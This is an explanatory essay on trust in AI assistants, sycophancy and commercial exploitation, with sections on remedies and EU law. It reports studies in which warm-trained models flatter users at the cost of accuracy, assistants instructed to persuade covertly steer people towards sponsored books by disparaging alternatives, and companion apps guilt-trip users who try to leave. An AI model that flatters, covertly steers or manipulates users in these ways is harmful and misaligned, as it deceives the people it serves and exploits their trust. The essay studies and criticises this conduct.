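Neither tailoring nor warmth significantly changed trust, so their effects can't have come through trust. Yet people who reported more "competent trust" lost more confidence in the experts and were more likely to reject the budget. Despite its name, this scale measured whether participants thought the assistant was honest, unbiased and "of integrity", which is closer to what Mayer and colleagues call integrity than to ability. Participants also answered it at the end, so some may have called the assistant honest because it had already convinced them.

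People who said they knew more about AI reported less trust in the assistant's competence but followed its advice more often. They may have thought they could judge its arguments for themselves.

The assistant's arguments stayed fixed, so the experiment tested only how they were presented. Personalising the arguments themselves may have a larger effect. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which explanations that matched users' own criteria for a decision raised agreement with an AI's advice in two tasks out of three. They also cite earlier findings that people trusted an assistant more when it shared their opinions. Their own assistant had no information about what participants had decided, so it could not agree with them.

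### What training for warmth does to advice

In the flood experiment, warmth consisted of greetings, praise and emojis added to the same arguments. When developers train a model to be warm, the advice itself can change. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,700 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

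The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests, which covered trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. Their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. When the user's message expressed sadness, the average gap grew to 11.9 points.

The warm models also showed more *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers measured this by adding false beliefs to questions, for example by asking for the capital of France and saying that it is probably London. On these questions, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals.

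Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth was responsible. One likely explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to spare someone's feelings. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

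Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. The models were older, and companies may have better ways to train for both warmth and accuracy. But the result shows that developers can't assume a model's manner has no effect on its accuracy. If sad users trust a warm assistant more, they may do so when its answers are least reliable.

Memory may also encourage sycophancy by giving a model more to agree with. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement in some models, though not in Meta's Llama 4 Scout. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants with memory personalise too much. Switching memory on made answers more deferential, whatever the user's background, while models without memory used more neutral and factual language.

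### Flattery and trust

An assistant that agrees with whoever is talking is in a sense personalising its advice, since it will tell both people in a quarrel that they were right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed people's actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. Some of the test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Even when the forum's users had decided that the person behaved badly, the models endorsed their behaviour 51 per cent of the time.

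In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version treated their behaviour as justified and the other as unjustified. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the approving version felt more certain that they had been right and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

They also trusted it more. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that trust in the AI's capability and reliability was 8 per cent higher, trust in its morality and integrity 9 per cent higher, and people were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Agreement clearly increased trust, unlike most of the humanlike cues in earlier experiments.

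However, this comparison may overstate how much agreement increases trust. The other version had instructions to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference in trust may come from people's dislike of being scolded. An impartial adviser might have earned nearly as much trust as the flattering one.

Participants did not seem to recognise the flattery. They described the approving AI as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. In two further experiments, people read a reply to an imagined dispute. A warm, humanlike style did not significantly change how much an approving reply affected their judgement, and neither did being told that a person, not an AI, had written it. The second result fits the view that people respond to machines as they do to people, at least when they hear what they want to hear. Good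 past performance does not easily explain it, since the AI had done nothing to show that its judgement was sound.

Approving of someone's behaviour in a quarrel is very different from advising them about medicines, but a tendency to agree can affect both. If the woman with hay fever says she has heard that one brand is best, an assistant that tends to agree may confirm it. She will then think the assistant sensible without having learned anything about the medicine.

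### Weeks of shared history

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. A participant who fills in a form and ten minutes later reads "based on your background in gardening" knows where the assistant got that information. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may have forgotten much of what they told it, so a well-chosen reference to their past could make them feel more understood. They may also have grown tired of its compliments, or got used to asking it before looking elsewhere. A single session can't show which of these effects matters most.

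*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the longer experiments. Its team includes the three researchers who trained the warm models. The study followed 1,364 Americans in four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters, such as relationships and habits, with an AI every other day. The AI agreed with people in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged people in the third. The fourth group had no AI.

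From the start, people with the agreeable AI felt more understood than those with the neutral one, and the gap widened over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. By the end, they were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. The difference in willingness was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with them.

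This comparison is fairer than the one with a disapproving AI because the neutral version neither agreed nor disagreed. It also suggests why agreement draws people back, since preference for the AI was linked to feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful, but not to feeling more certain about what to do. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who preferred the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice.

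In the three-week study, the researchers reset the AI after every conversation, so it had no memory of earlier ones. People still felt more and more understood, even by the neutral version. Anyone who saw the same trend in a product with memory might easily attribute it to the memory.

*Tailored to you* (2026) supports this suspicion. Over several sessions, it compared chatbots that drew on a survey or on memories of the user with one that used neither. People rated the chatbot as more competent over time, but by about the same amount in every group. Personalisation also made no detectable difference to how appropriate they found its answers. Simply getting used to an assistant may make it seem more capable.

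Other longer studies are more consistent with an effect. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites a month-long experiment by Bickmore and Picard in which a program's deliberate efforts to build a relationship affected how much people liked and trusted it, and whether they wanted to continue. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people who used a companion with memory for 14 days. Its average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, while people wrote shorter messages to it each day. The researchers link memory to a sense of personalisation, but link continued engagement to growing familiarity.

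Even a month is short compared with how long people may keep an assistant, and these studies mostly measured people's opinions. An assistant with a year of memories can use details about its user, such as the fact that she drives, to give her better advice, but also to flatter her more accurately. To separate these effects, researchers would have to switch memory on for some long-term users and off for others, give both groups some bad advice, and record who follows it.

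## The argument that platforms exploit misplaced trust

Whether an assistant uses what it remembers about a customer to help her or to sell to her is mostly up to the company that runs it. Critics argue that companies exploit their users' trust. Their argument has four premises:

1. People trust assistants more than the assistants' records justify.
2. The company behind an assistant controls the features that encourage this trust.
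3. The company's interests can differ from the user's.
4. Users can't easily tell when they differ.

If these are all true, a company can use people's trust to benefit itself in ways that harm them. Whether any company does so depends on how it earns money and what its assistant tells people.

There is good evidence that people sometimes trust assistants too much. Without feedback, people followed an always-wrong adviser about as often as an always-right one. Jones and colleagues also found that people who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted persuasion best, so some users are probably easier to mislead than others. But people can also trust too little, which leaves companies less trust to exploit. Logg and colleagues' participants gave an algorithm much less weight than its accuracy deserved.

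Companies choose an assistant's name, voice and manner, but these features may affect trust less than critics suppose. In most experiments with text chatbots, a more humanlike design added little or no trust. Agreeing with people increased their trust more, and companies influence how much an assistant agrees through the way they train its model. An assistant that keeps telling users they are right is therefore a better example for the critics than one with a human name.

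### Mistaking a service for a friend

The security expert Bruce Schneier gives one of the clearest versions of the argument in *AI and Trust* (2023). He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which depends on knowing someone's character, from social trust, which is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave reliably. Someone can trust a friend to deliver a package because she knows him. She can trust the post office to deliver it without knowing anyone who works there, because laws and security systems make it reliable.

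Schneier thinks people often mistake companies for friends when they are only services. He expects this confusion to get worse with AI because it talks. People tend to assume that a thing is what it appears to be. That works with other people, but an assistant can talk like a friend while following a company's secret instructions. Schneier calls such services "double agents" because they seem to work for the user while also working for their owners. His example is a chatbot that recommends a hotel because the hotel pays the AI company a kickback. He calls this "hidden exploitation" and separates it from other ways trust in AI can go wrong, such as believing an assistant is an expert because it sounds confident.

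An assistant may also secretly serve parties other than the company that provides it. In a later talk, also titled *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2025) warns that criminals or foreign governments may tamper with an assistant's training data or instructions. The user would then get biased advice even if the company did not want to mislead her.

Schneier also claims that companies want people to mistake AI for a friend. He points out that they could have made assistants look more like search engines, but that doesn't establish their motive. Many users say they want more humanlike assistants, which is reason enough for a company to build them.

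The claim that people think of assistants as friends is also doubtful, at least for voice assistants, since few of the Alexa owners Seymour and Van Kleek surveyed felt very close to Alexa. But the argument doesn't depend on that claim. Manzini and colleagues warn that people who ask an assistant for medical advice may expect it to have the same duties as a doctor. A company could benefit from that mistake as much with a blunt, machinelike speaker as with a friendly one.

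### Dishonest anthropomorphism

Researchers in law and robotics object to a related practice, which they call *dishonest anthropomorphism*. The objection goes back to Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017), who proposed "honest anthropomorphism" in *Averting Robot Eyes* as one of five principles for protecting privacy around home robots. They imagined a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. We can safely assume that a person who looks away has stopped watching, and the robot's design exploits that assumption.

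Leong and Selinger (2019), in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut*, developed this idea into a classification of dishonest designs and the harms they can cause. Others use the term more broadly. *Robots-Dont-Cry* (2022) applies it to machines that use people's instinctive reactions to build false trust or persuade them deceptively. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) gives the example of a chatbot that told someone it had been in love only once, in a relationship that failed because of the distance.

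In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher objects that the term covers two very different things. The chatbot pretends to have a romantic past, while the robot hides a camera. He thinks that showing humanlike feelings is usually not deceptive. We can't look inside other people's minds, so we judge whether a friend's affection is real by how the friend behaves. He argues that if a robot behaves like a friend consistently and in enough ways, its user is justified in treating the friendship as real. His opponents include Sherry Turkle, who holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling".

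The two sides do agree about hidden cameras and hidden motives. Danaher considers these the most serious kind of deception, and calls them betrayal when the machine has become a companion. Some philosophers say a machine can disappoint people but never betray them. Danaher replies that companies market some robots as friends and carers, so they shouldn't escape the duty of loyalty that goes with those roles just because a robot fills them.

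Danaher suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Edmond Rostand's play, in which Cyrano writes love letters on behalf of the handsome Christian and Roxane falls in love with a man who doesn't exist. For the woman buying antihistamines, this is a more useful question than whether the speaker's warmth is sincere. A warm voice does her no harm if the advice is impartial. The risk is that a manufacturer has paid for the recommendation, which is possible whatever the voice sounds like.

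Danaher's defence of humanlike cues has a weakness when applied to commercial assistants. He tells users to check whether a machine behaves consistently, but each user sees only her own conversations. A smart speaker that favours one brand might seem consistent to her, and the bias might show only when someone compares the recommendations given to thousands of customers.

### How companies make money from assistants

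The conflict between advertisers and people looking for information is older than chatbots. Schneier notes in *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI* that Google's founders warned about it in the 1998 paper that introduced their search engine, writing that advertising income "often provides an incentive to provide poor quality search results". Paid links now appear at the top of Google's results.

Companies have begun to use AI assistants to advertise and sell products. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) note in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* that Microsoft had started to label advertisements in its search chatbot, and that Amazon and Walmart were building assistants to guide shoppers through their own stores. In 2025, the companion apps PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro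 (2026) report in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that major AI companies were experimenting with sponsored content by April 2026, although some in the industry had earlier called advertising in chats "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Salvi and colleagues attribute the change to the high cost of training and running models, which revenue has not covered.

An advertisement beside an answer is different from an answer that an advertiser has influenced. A user can ignore a labelled box next to the chat. But if an advertiser's payment affects which antihistamine the assistant recommends or how it describes the others, the user can't separate the advertising from the advice. The fact that companies sell advertising doesn't show that they let advertisers influence answers.

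A company can also have a conflict of interest without selling advertisements. Werner and colleagues mention a partnership between OpenAI and the publisher Axel Springer, meant to direct people to the publisher's news sites when they ask ChatGPT for news. A shop's own assistant can favour whatever earns the shop the most. An assistant can also favour a brand by accident, because its training data mentioned that brand more often. The customer might then get equally bad advice without anyone exploiting her.

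### Steering a choice between two products

Werner and colleagues tested whether an assistant can steer shoppers without their noticing. Participants made a hypothetical choice between two products, which they learned about from a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. The researchers had told the assistant to ask about people's preferences and subtly promote one of the products, but not to lie.

Werner and colleagues estimate that about 36 per cent of participants would have switched products if the assistant had promoted the other one. People also rated the promoted product as 19 per cent more attractive. The 36 per cent estimate comes from comparing two assistants with opposite biases, so a comparison with a neutral assistant would probably show a smaller effect.

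Sixty-one per cent of participants noticed that the assistant was trying to influence them. The effect was weaker among them than among the rest, but it didn't disappear. So the experiment only partly supports the premise that users can't tell when they are being influenced, and it suggests that noticing may not be enough to protect them. A bias towards one product should also have been easier to spot with just two to discuss than it would be in a large shop. Participants had little reason to resist, because nobody was spending money.

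### Sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues ran a more realistic test in early 2026. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page. Others talked to an assistant running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

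In two of the groups, sponsored books came first but were not promoted in any other way. In the other three, the researchers told the assistant to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three groups received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books. In another, the researchers also told the assistant to hide what it was doing.

The last column of the table shows participants' average score for detecting the promotion. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

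| How people chose | People | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with warning and labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade secretly | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

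Instructing the assistant to persuade made a very large difference. Replacing the search page with a conversation made little difference, and the gap between 22.4 and 26.8 per cent could easily be due to chance. This does not fit well with the view that conversation itself makes people easy to exploit. People were influenced mainly by what the assistant said about the books, and the five models were about equally persuasive.

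The assistants rarely made things up. They wrote about 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another book, and often attached warnings or reservations to the others. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant had criticised the alternatives or described them without enthusiasm. The assistants chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these links don't prove that the tactics worked. But they suggest how a smart speaker could steer someone without saying anything false. It could say that one antihistamine makes some people drowsy, and leave out that the brand it recommends does too.

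Only 22.3 per cent of people noticed any bias when the assistant was openly persuasive, and only 14.6 per cent did when it was instructed to hide it. The assistant with those instructions sold fewer of the imaginary sponsor's books than the openly persuasive one, but still sold far more than simply putting them first did.

Labels and a warning made no statistically significant difference, but that doesn't mean they are useless. From the published margins of error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about:

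−5.7 ± 1.96 × √(2.4² + 2.5²) ≈ −12.5 to +1.1 percentage points

The labels might therefore have stopped between none and an eighth of all participants from choosing a sponsored book. The two groups took part about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable. The low detection score in the labelled group is also hard to interpret, because some people may have seen the labels but not thought of labelled promotion as bias.

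### Whether the steered readers were worse off

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people who had been talked into a book wanted it as much as those who had chosen freely. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book.

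This result may understate the harm that steering can do, because the experiment made harm unlikely. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random from those that matched a request, so a sponsored book was on average as good a match as any other. A real company would promote whichever book earned it the most, which might be more expensive or worse. The researchers also didn't let people swap their book for another after learning the truth. Someone who would have preferred a different novel, but liked the sponsored one better than a dollar, would have kept it and looked satisfied.

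The experiment shows how much an assistant can influence a small decision when someone tells it to sell. The researchers wrote those instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that any commercial assistant follows similar ones.

### Messages that keep people from leaving

Evidence about commercial products comes from companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers also examined three sets of conversations and found farewells in 11.5 to 23.2 per cent of them, depending on the set.

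The researchers used GPT-4o to play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times on each app and counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or ignored the goodbye.

On average, 37.4 per cent of the replies from five of the apps were manipulative. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, promotes mental wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation. It produced no manipulative replies, so companion apps can evidently work without them.

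De Freitas and colleagues suspect that the apps do this because their makers earn more when people stay longer. The figures fit that explanation only loosely, since Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika and Character.ai had higher rates without advertising. However, all five sold premium features, so each had some reason to keep its users. The replies may also have come from training on human stories, which often include clingy lovers, or from the many characters that Character.ai's users create. A company that knows about such replies and leaves them in place is still responsible for them, even if it did not plan them.

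The replies do keep people talking. In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. Those who got a polite goodbye in return stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Other tactics, including a message in which the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

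Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led some people to reply to the more aggressive messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, but politeness seems to have mattered. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people had replied, and found that about 43 per cent included a courteous response and 75 per cent repeated that the person was leaving. One participant told the chatbot that had grabbed their arm that they might be free after eight that evening. CASA predicts this kind of behaviour, which here puts people at a small disadvantage.

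Participants lost only a minute and a half, and they were being paid to take part. The tactic also didn't depend on built-up trust. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. These results are better evidence that companies can exploit curiosity and good manners than that they exploit misplaced trust.

Fear of losing customers should discourage companies from using the crudest of these tactics, but not the most effective one. De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to read one of the exchanges and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the grabbed arm and 43 after "one more thing". People recognised that last message as more manipulative than the neutral one, but it did not make them more likely to say they would leave.

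### The different wrongs involved

People often use "exploitation" to cover several complaints, and evidence for one may not support another. One is deception, which means giving someone a false belief. The smart speaker would deceive the woman with hay fever if it told her it had compared every brand when it had considered only those whose makers paid.

People can manipulate someone without deceiving her, by playing on her feelings or habits instead of giving her reasons. A user who reads "You're leaving already?" may know that the message is meant to keep her in the app and still feel awkward about going.

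A conflict of interest can exist before anyone has received bad advice. A judge who hears his brother's case has one even if his ruling is fair, and so does a company that takes commission on the medicines its assistant recommends. Such conflicts are objectionable partly because nobody else can tell whether the ruling or the advice was fair.

Privacy is a separate problem, because a company can wrong its users by what it learns from them even if it never sells them anything. *Personalisation within bounds* cites research by Kronemann and colleagues in which personalisation made people more willing to give personal information to a digital assistant. Kaminski and colleagues worry about home robots that intrude on people's personal boundaries, a harm separate from any misuse of the data.

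Some users have much more to lose than others. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small share of users told a companion chatbot about a mental health crisis, and often got an inadequate or harmful reply. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay, some users described something like grief. These cases don't necessarily involve exploitation, since a careless company can hurt lonely people without gaining from it. But people this attached to a product would find it hard to leave if the company raised its price.

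### What can be said for the platforms

The obvious reply to the critics is that users know they are talking to a machine, and many like it to seem human. Treating them all as victims of a trick would be condescending.

But people can know that an assistant is a machine without knowing whose interests it serves. In the book experiment, people knew they were talking to AI, but most didn't notice that it favoured certain books. Familiarity may not help much either, since Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that frequent users of AI saw the chatbot as no less humanlike than infrequent users did.

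Humanlike features also have benefits. *AnthroScore* (2024) is mainly concerned with the harms of describing technology in human terms, but it cites research in which anthropomorphism helped people to learn, and helped those with less technical knowledge to understand a machine. Seymour and Van Kleek note that blind people use voice assistants as aids. Many people also find it easier to describe what they want than to work through a list of filters. Salvi and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with the assistants than with the search page, although they were no more confident that their book would suit them. These are good reasons to keep assistants conversational, but they don't justify hidden sponsorship, because an assistant can be just as easy to talk to without it.

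Another reply is that human sellers also use charm. A bookseller may praise a novel he wants to get rid of, and people generally accept this. Werner and colleagues accept the comparison but note that one assistant can persuade millions of people at once, each with different arguments. Customers also know that a shop assistant works for the shop, whereas a smart speaker sits in the kitchen, sets timers and answers children's questions, and gives no sign of when it has started selling. Still, neither shopping experiment included a human seller, so we don't know whether an assistant steers people more effectively than a skilled salesman would.

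The platforms' best defence is that there is little evidence of serious harm. The experiments involved free books, imaginary purchases and a minute or two of extra conversation. No participant bought an unsuitable medicine or lost their savings. The experiments show that companies can steer people, and some companies have a business motive to do so, but this does not show that people are generally worse off for using assistants.

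### When persuasion becomes exploitation

A company that praises its own product is persuading people, and they can allow for that because they know the praise comes from the seller. A company exploits people when it gains at their expense by relying on trust or a weakness that they would guard against if they understood what it was doing.

If the smart speaker says, "This brand's maker pays us, and it's on offer today," that is ordinary persuasion, however pleasant the voice. But if it recommends the same brand without mentioning the payment, when an equally good one costs half as much, the company is exploiting the woman, even though the medicine works. She pays extra because she thinks the advice is for her benefit, and the company profits from her mistake. If the sponsored brand is as good and as cheap as any other, the company has still deceived her about its reasons, but it hasn't exploited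 her, because she is no worse off.

Humanlike cues become part of the wrong when a company uses them to stop people asking questions they would otherwise ask, or to make it harder for them to leave. A friendly assistant may still give impartial advice, and a company can exploit people without such cues, for example by using a plain list of search results when people think the order reflects quality.

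Exploitation is harder to judge when the company discloses the payment. If the speaker mentions it and a customer buys the more expensive brand anyway, she has usually made her own choice, even though the company benefits. But more than half of the readers who saw the "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book. If a company learns from its own tests that its labels don't change what people buy, and that customers who follow the assistant's advice regularly overpay, it can no longer use the label as proof that they knew what they were agreeing to.

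## What design and law can do

Companies can exploit misplaced trust only if four conditions hold: people trust assistants too much, companies control what encourages that trust, companies' interests differ from users' interests, and users can't tell when they differ. Removing any of these conditions would help. The most common requirement in new laws is that companies tell people they are talking to a machine. This does little for the woman with hay fever, because she already knew the speaker was a machine when she bought it.

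### Telling people it is a machine

A chatbot can state in its first message that it is an AI, and a smart speaker can say so during set-up. The notice is easy to add and corrects the excess trust that comes from mistaking a program for a person. That mistake can affect people's feelings, as it did when Kleinert and colleagues labelled an AI as human.

There is less evidence that a notice changes what people believe or buy. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, an approving reply had much the same effect whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people knew they were talking to an AI, yet most of those with the persuasive assistant chose a sponsored book. CASA predicts this, because it describes a habit of treating computers socially that persists even when people know they are dealing with one. A notice can correct the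 false belief that an assistant is a person, but it can't stop this habit.

A notice that says "I'm an AI" may increase people's reliance on an assistant. In Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment, the same advice had 50% more influence when people thought it came from an algorithm. Someone who believes that software is good at comparing medicines could see the notice as a reason to follow the assistant's advice.

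Some laws also require reminders for certain users after two or three hours of use. Most people would never see one. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants with the engaging voice talked to ChatGPT for 6.16 minutes a day on average, so a typical participant would have needed almost three weeks to reach two hours in total:

120 ÷ 6.16 ≈ 19.5 days

Reminders therefore reach only the heaviest users, who in that trial were also the loneliest and most dependent. These are the right people to worry about, but they probably already know they are talking to a machine. If suppressing a social response takes effort, as Reeves and Nass thought, a pop-up might work for a minute or two. After the tenth, people may dismiss it as they do a cookie notice. A reminder that nobody is listening could also hurt someone who has just described a terrible day. A trial that showed reminders to some heavy users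 and not to others would be easy to run and a better basis than guesswork for choosing how often to show them.

### Making assistants less humanlike

A company controls how human its assistant seems, so a regulator could tell it to drop the name, the emojis and the chatty manner. But this would do little to lower trust in a text chatbot if adding those features barely raises it. The case for such a rule is a little stronger for speech, since people kept more trust in a partner with a smiling voice even when it cheated them. The drawback is that many users like humanlike assistants, and some blind people depend on talking ones.

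Flattery is a better target. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold-trained models were about as accurate as the originals or more so, so a developer need not give up accuracy to make a model less agreeable. The developer could also run the same team's sycophancy test on each new version. But in another of the team's experiments, just over half of people chose to keep the agreeable AI, so a company that cuts flattery when its rivals don't may lose customers to them. A rule that binds every company would remove that disadvantage.

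Messages that delay people who are trying to leave are even easier to remove. The wellbeing app Flourish produced none in De Freitas and colleagues' tests. When someone says goodbye, the assistant can say goodbye back, and only the company loses, by giving up another minute and a half of that person's time.

### Accuracy records and feedback

Showing people how well an assistant has performed can help correct excessive trust. In the study by Jones and colleagues, participants adjusted to an adviser's record only when they received feedback. A travel assistant could show how long a journey took beside its forecast. A shopping assistant could report, the day after a purchase, that another shop had the same medicine for half the price, although the company that made the sale has little reason to build that feature.

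A published accuracy score is easier to provide but can mislead. Suppose an assistant answers 900 general questions with 99 per cent accuracy and 100 questions about products with 60 per cent accuracy. Its overall score is:

(891 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 95.1 per cent

The woman choosing an antihistamine needs to know the score of 60, so the company would have to publish scores by subject. Even then, people may pay less attention to the scores than to what other users do, as participants did in Alexander and colleagues' maze experiment.

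Feedback can also lead people to abandon a good system for something worse, because they see it make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, this happened even when people could see that the alternative had a worse record. Many of Jones and colleagues' participants still followed an adviser that was always wrong, despite receiving feedback.

An accuracy score also cannot reveal bias when a question has several acceptable answers. If four antihistamines would suit a user equally well, an assistant can always recommend the one that pays commission without ever giving a wrong answer.

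### Labelling and separating paid recommendations

Labels are meant to help users tell when an assistant is selling. In the book experiment, a warning and labels roughly doubled people's average score for detecting promotion, but the share who chose a sponsored book was only 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

The same experiment suggests that a stronger remedy would be to let sponsors pay for a place in a list, but not for the assistant to promote their products. When sponsored books merely came first and the assistant had no instructions to promote them, 26.8 per cent of people chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent when it did. This difference of 34.4 points is about six times the apparent effect of the labels, so such a rule might prevent most of the steering. It would also stop platforms from selling the most valuable thing they have to offer, and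 some might respond by charging users.

Advertisements are harder to separate on a smart speaker, which has no list or margin. The speaker could name the sponsor before the product, so that the listener hears the warning first, or read advertisements in a different voice. Neither would cost much to try. The timing of disclosure also matters, because some people care once they know. When Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsorship afterwards, about one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up. A customer who learns about a commission only from her receipt should at least be able to cancel.

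### Control over memory

An assistant can show people what it has stored about them and let them correct it, delete it or switch memory off. This limits one of the features that companies control and protects people's privacy even when no one is trying to sell them anything.

Deleting the information an assistant stores about a user would probably do little to make it less persuasive, because personalisation added very little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Switching memory off may reduce flattery, since memory made answers more deferential in the tests in *OP-Bench*. But a user who deletes everything also loses good advice. For example, a smart speaker with no record that a user drives might suggest a medicine that makes her drowsy.

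A better setting would let her choose which purposes the assistant can use a fact for. For example, it could use her job when checking side effects, but not when choosing which advertisement to play. Someone else would have to check that the company respected this setting, because she couldn't.

### A duty of loyalty

All of these remedies depend on users noticing more, and they leave the company's interests as they are. A *duty of loyalty* would restrict what the company may do by obliging it to put users' interests before its own, as lawyers and trustees must do for their clients. Under such a duty, the company behind the speaker could not let a commission decide which antihistamine to recommend, and the woman would be protected even if she never thought about commissions.

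Engineers could keep data on manufacturers' payments away from the system that ranks medicines. An auditor could then ask the assistant for a non-drowsy antihistamine ten thousand times, with and without a recorded payment from one manufacturer, and see whether the recommendations changed. The audit could reveal a bias that no single customer would notice in her own conversations.

Loyalty is harder to define when the user's wishes conflict. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister may want to hear that she was right, but be better off hearing that she wasn't. A company required to serve her "real" interests could become preachy, or could claim that whatever she clicks on is in her interest. A narrow duty not to profit from biased advice avoids most of this difficulty. Its drawback is that free assistants need income, and people who can't afford a subscription would lose most if advertising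 disappeared.

### European law

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, and the bans still apply after amendments that postponed other parts of the Act (Data Protection Report, 2026). They cover assistants of any kind, including shopping assistants, but the threshold is high. The main ban covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a choice that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Paying a few euros too much for hay fever tablets is unlikely to count as significant harm, but being talked out of a medicine someone needed might.

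The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Goodwin's alert *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that providers of chatbots and virtual assistants must make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. This duty covers an ordinary shopping assistant, but the Act makes an exception where it is obvious that people are dealing with AI, as it may be with a smart speaker. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, counts four duties in the same article of the Act. One concerns emotion recognition, so a company whose speaker inferred its owner's mood from her voice would probably have to tell her.

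Providers must also mark synthetic text, sound and images in a machine-readable form. Systems on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The mark helps software detect an artificial voice, but it doesn't help the person listening. None of the four duties concerns who paid for a recommendation.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 isn't about AI, but it fits that problem better. It forbids misleading omissions by any trader that targets consumers in the EU. A company probably already breaks it if its smart speaker recommends a brand for money without disclosing the payment. It is hard, though, to prove that the payment influenced the advice.

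On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) keeps the substance of the old rules and adds new ones on addictive design, unfair personalisation and *dark patterns*, which are designs that trick or pressure people into choices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final text entered into force. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

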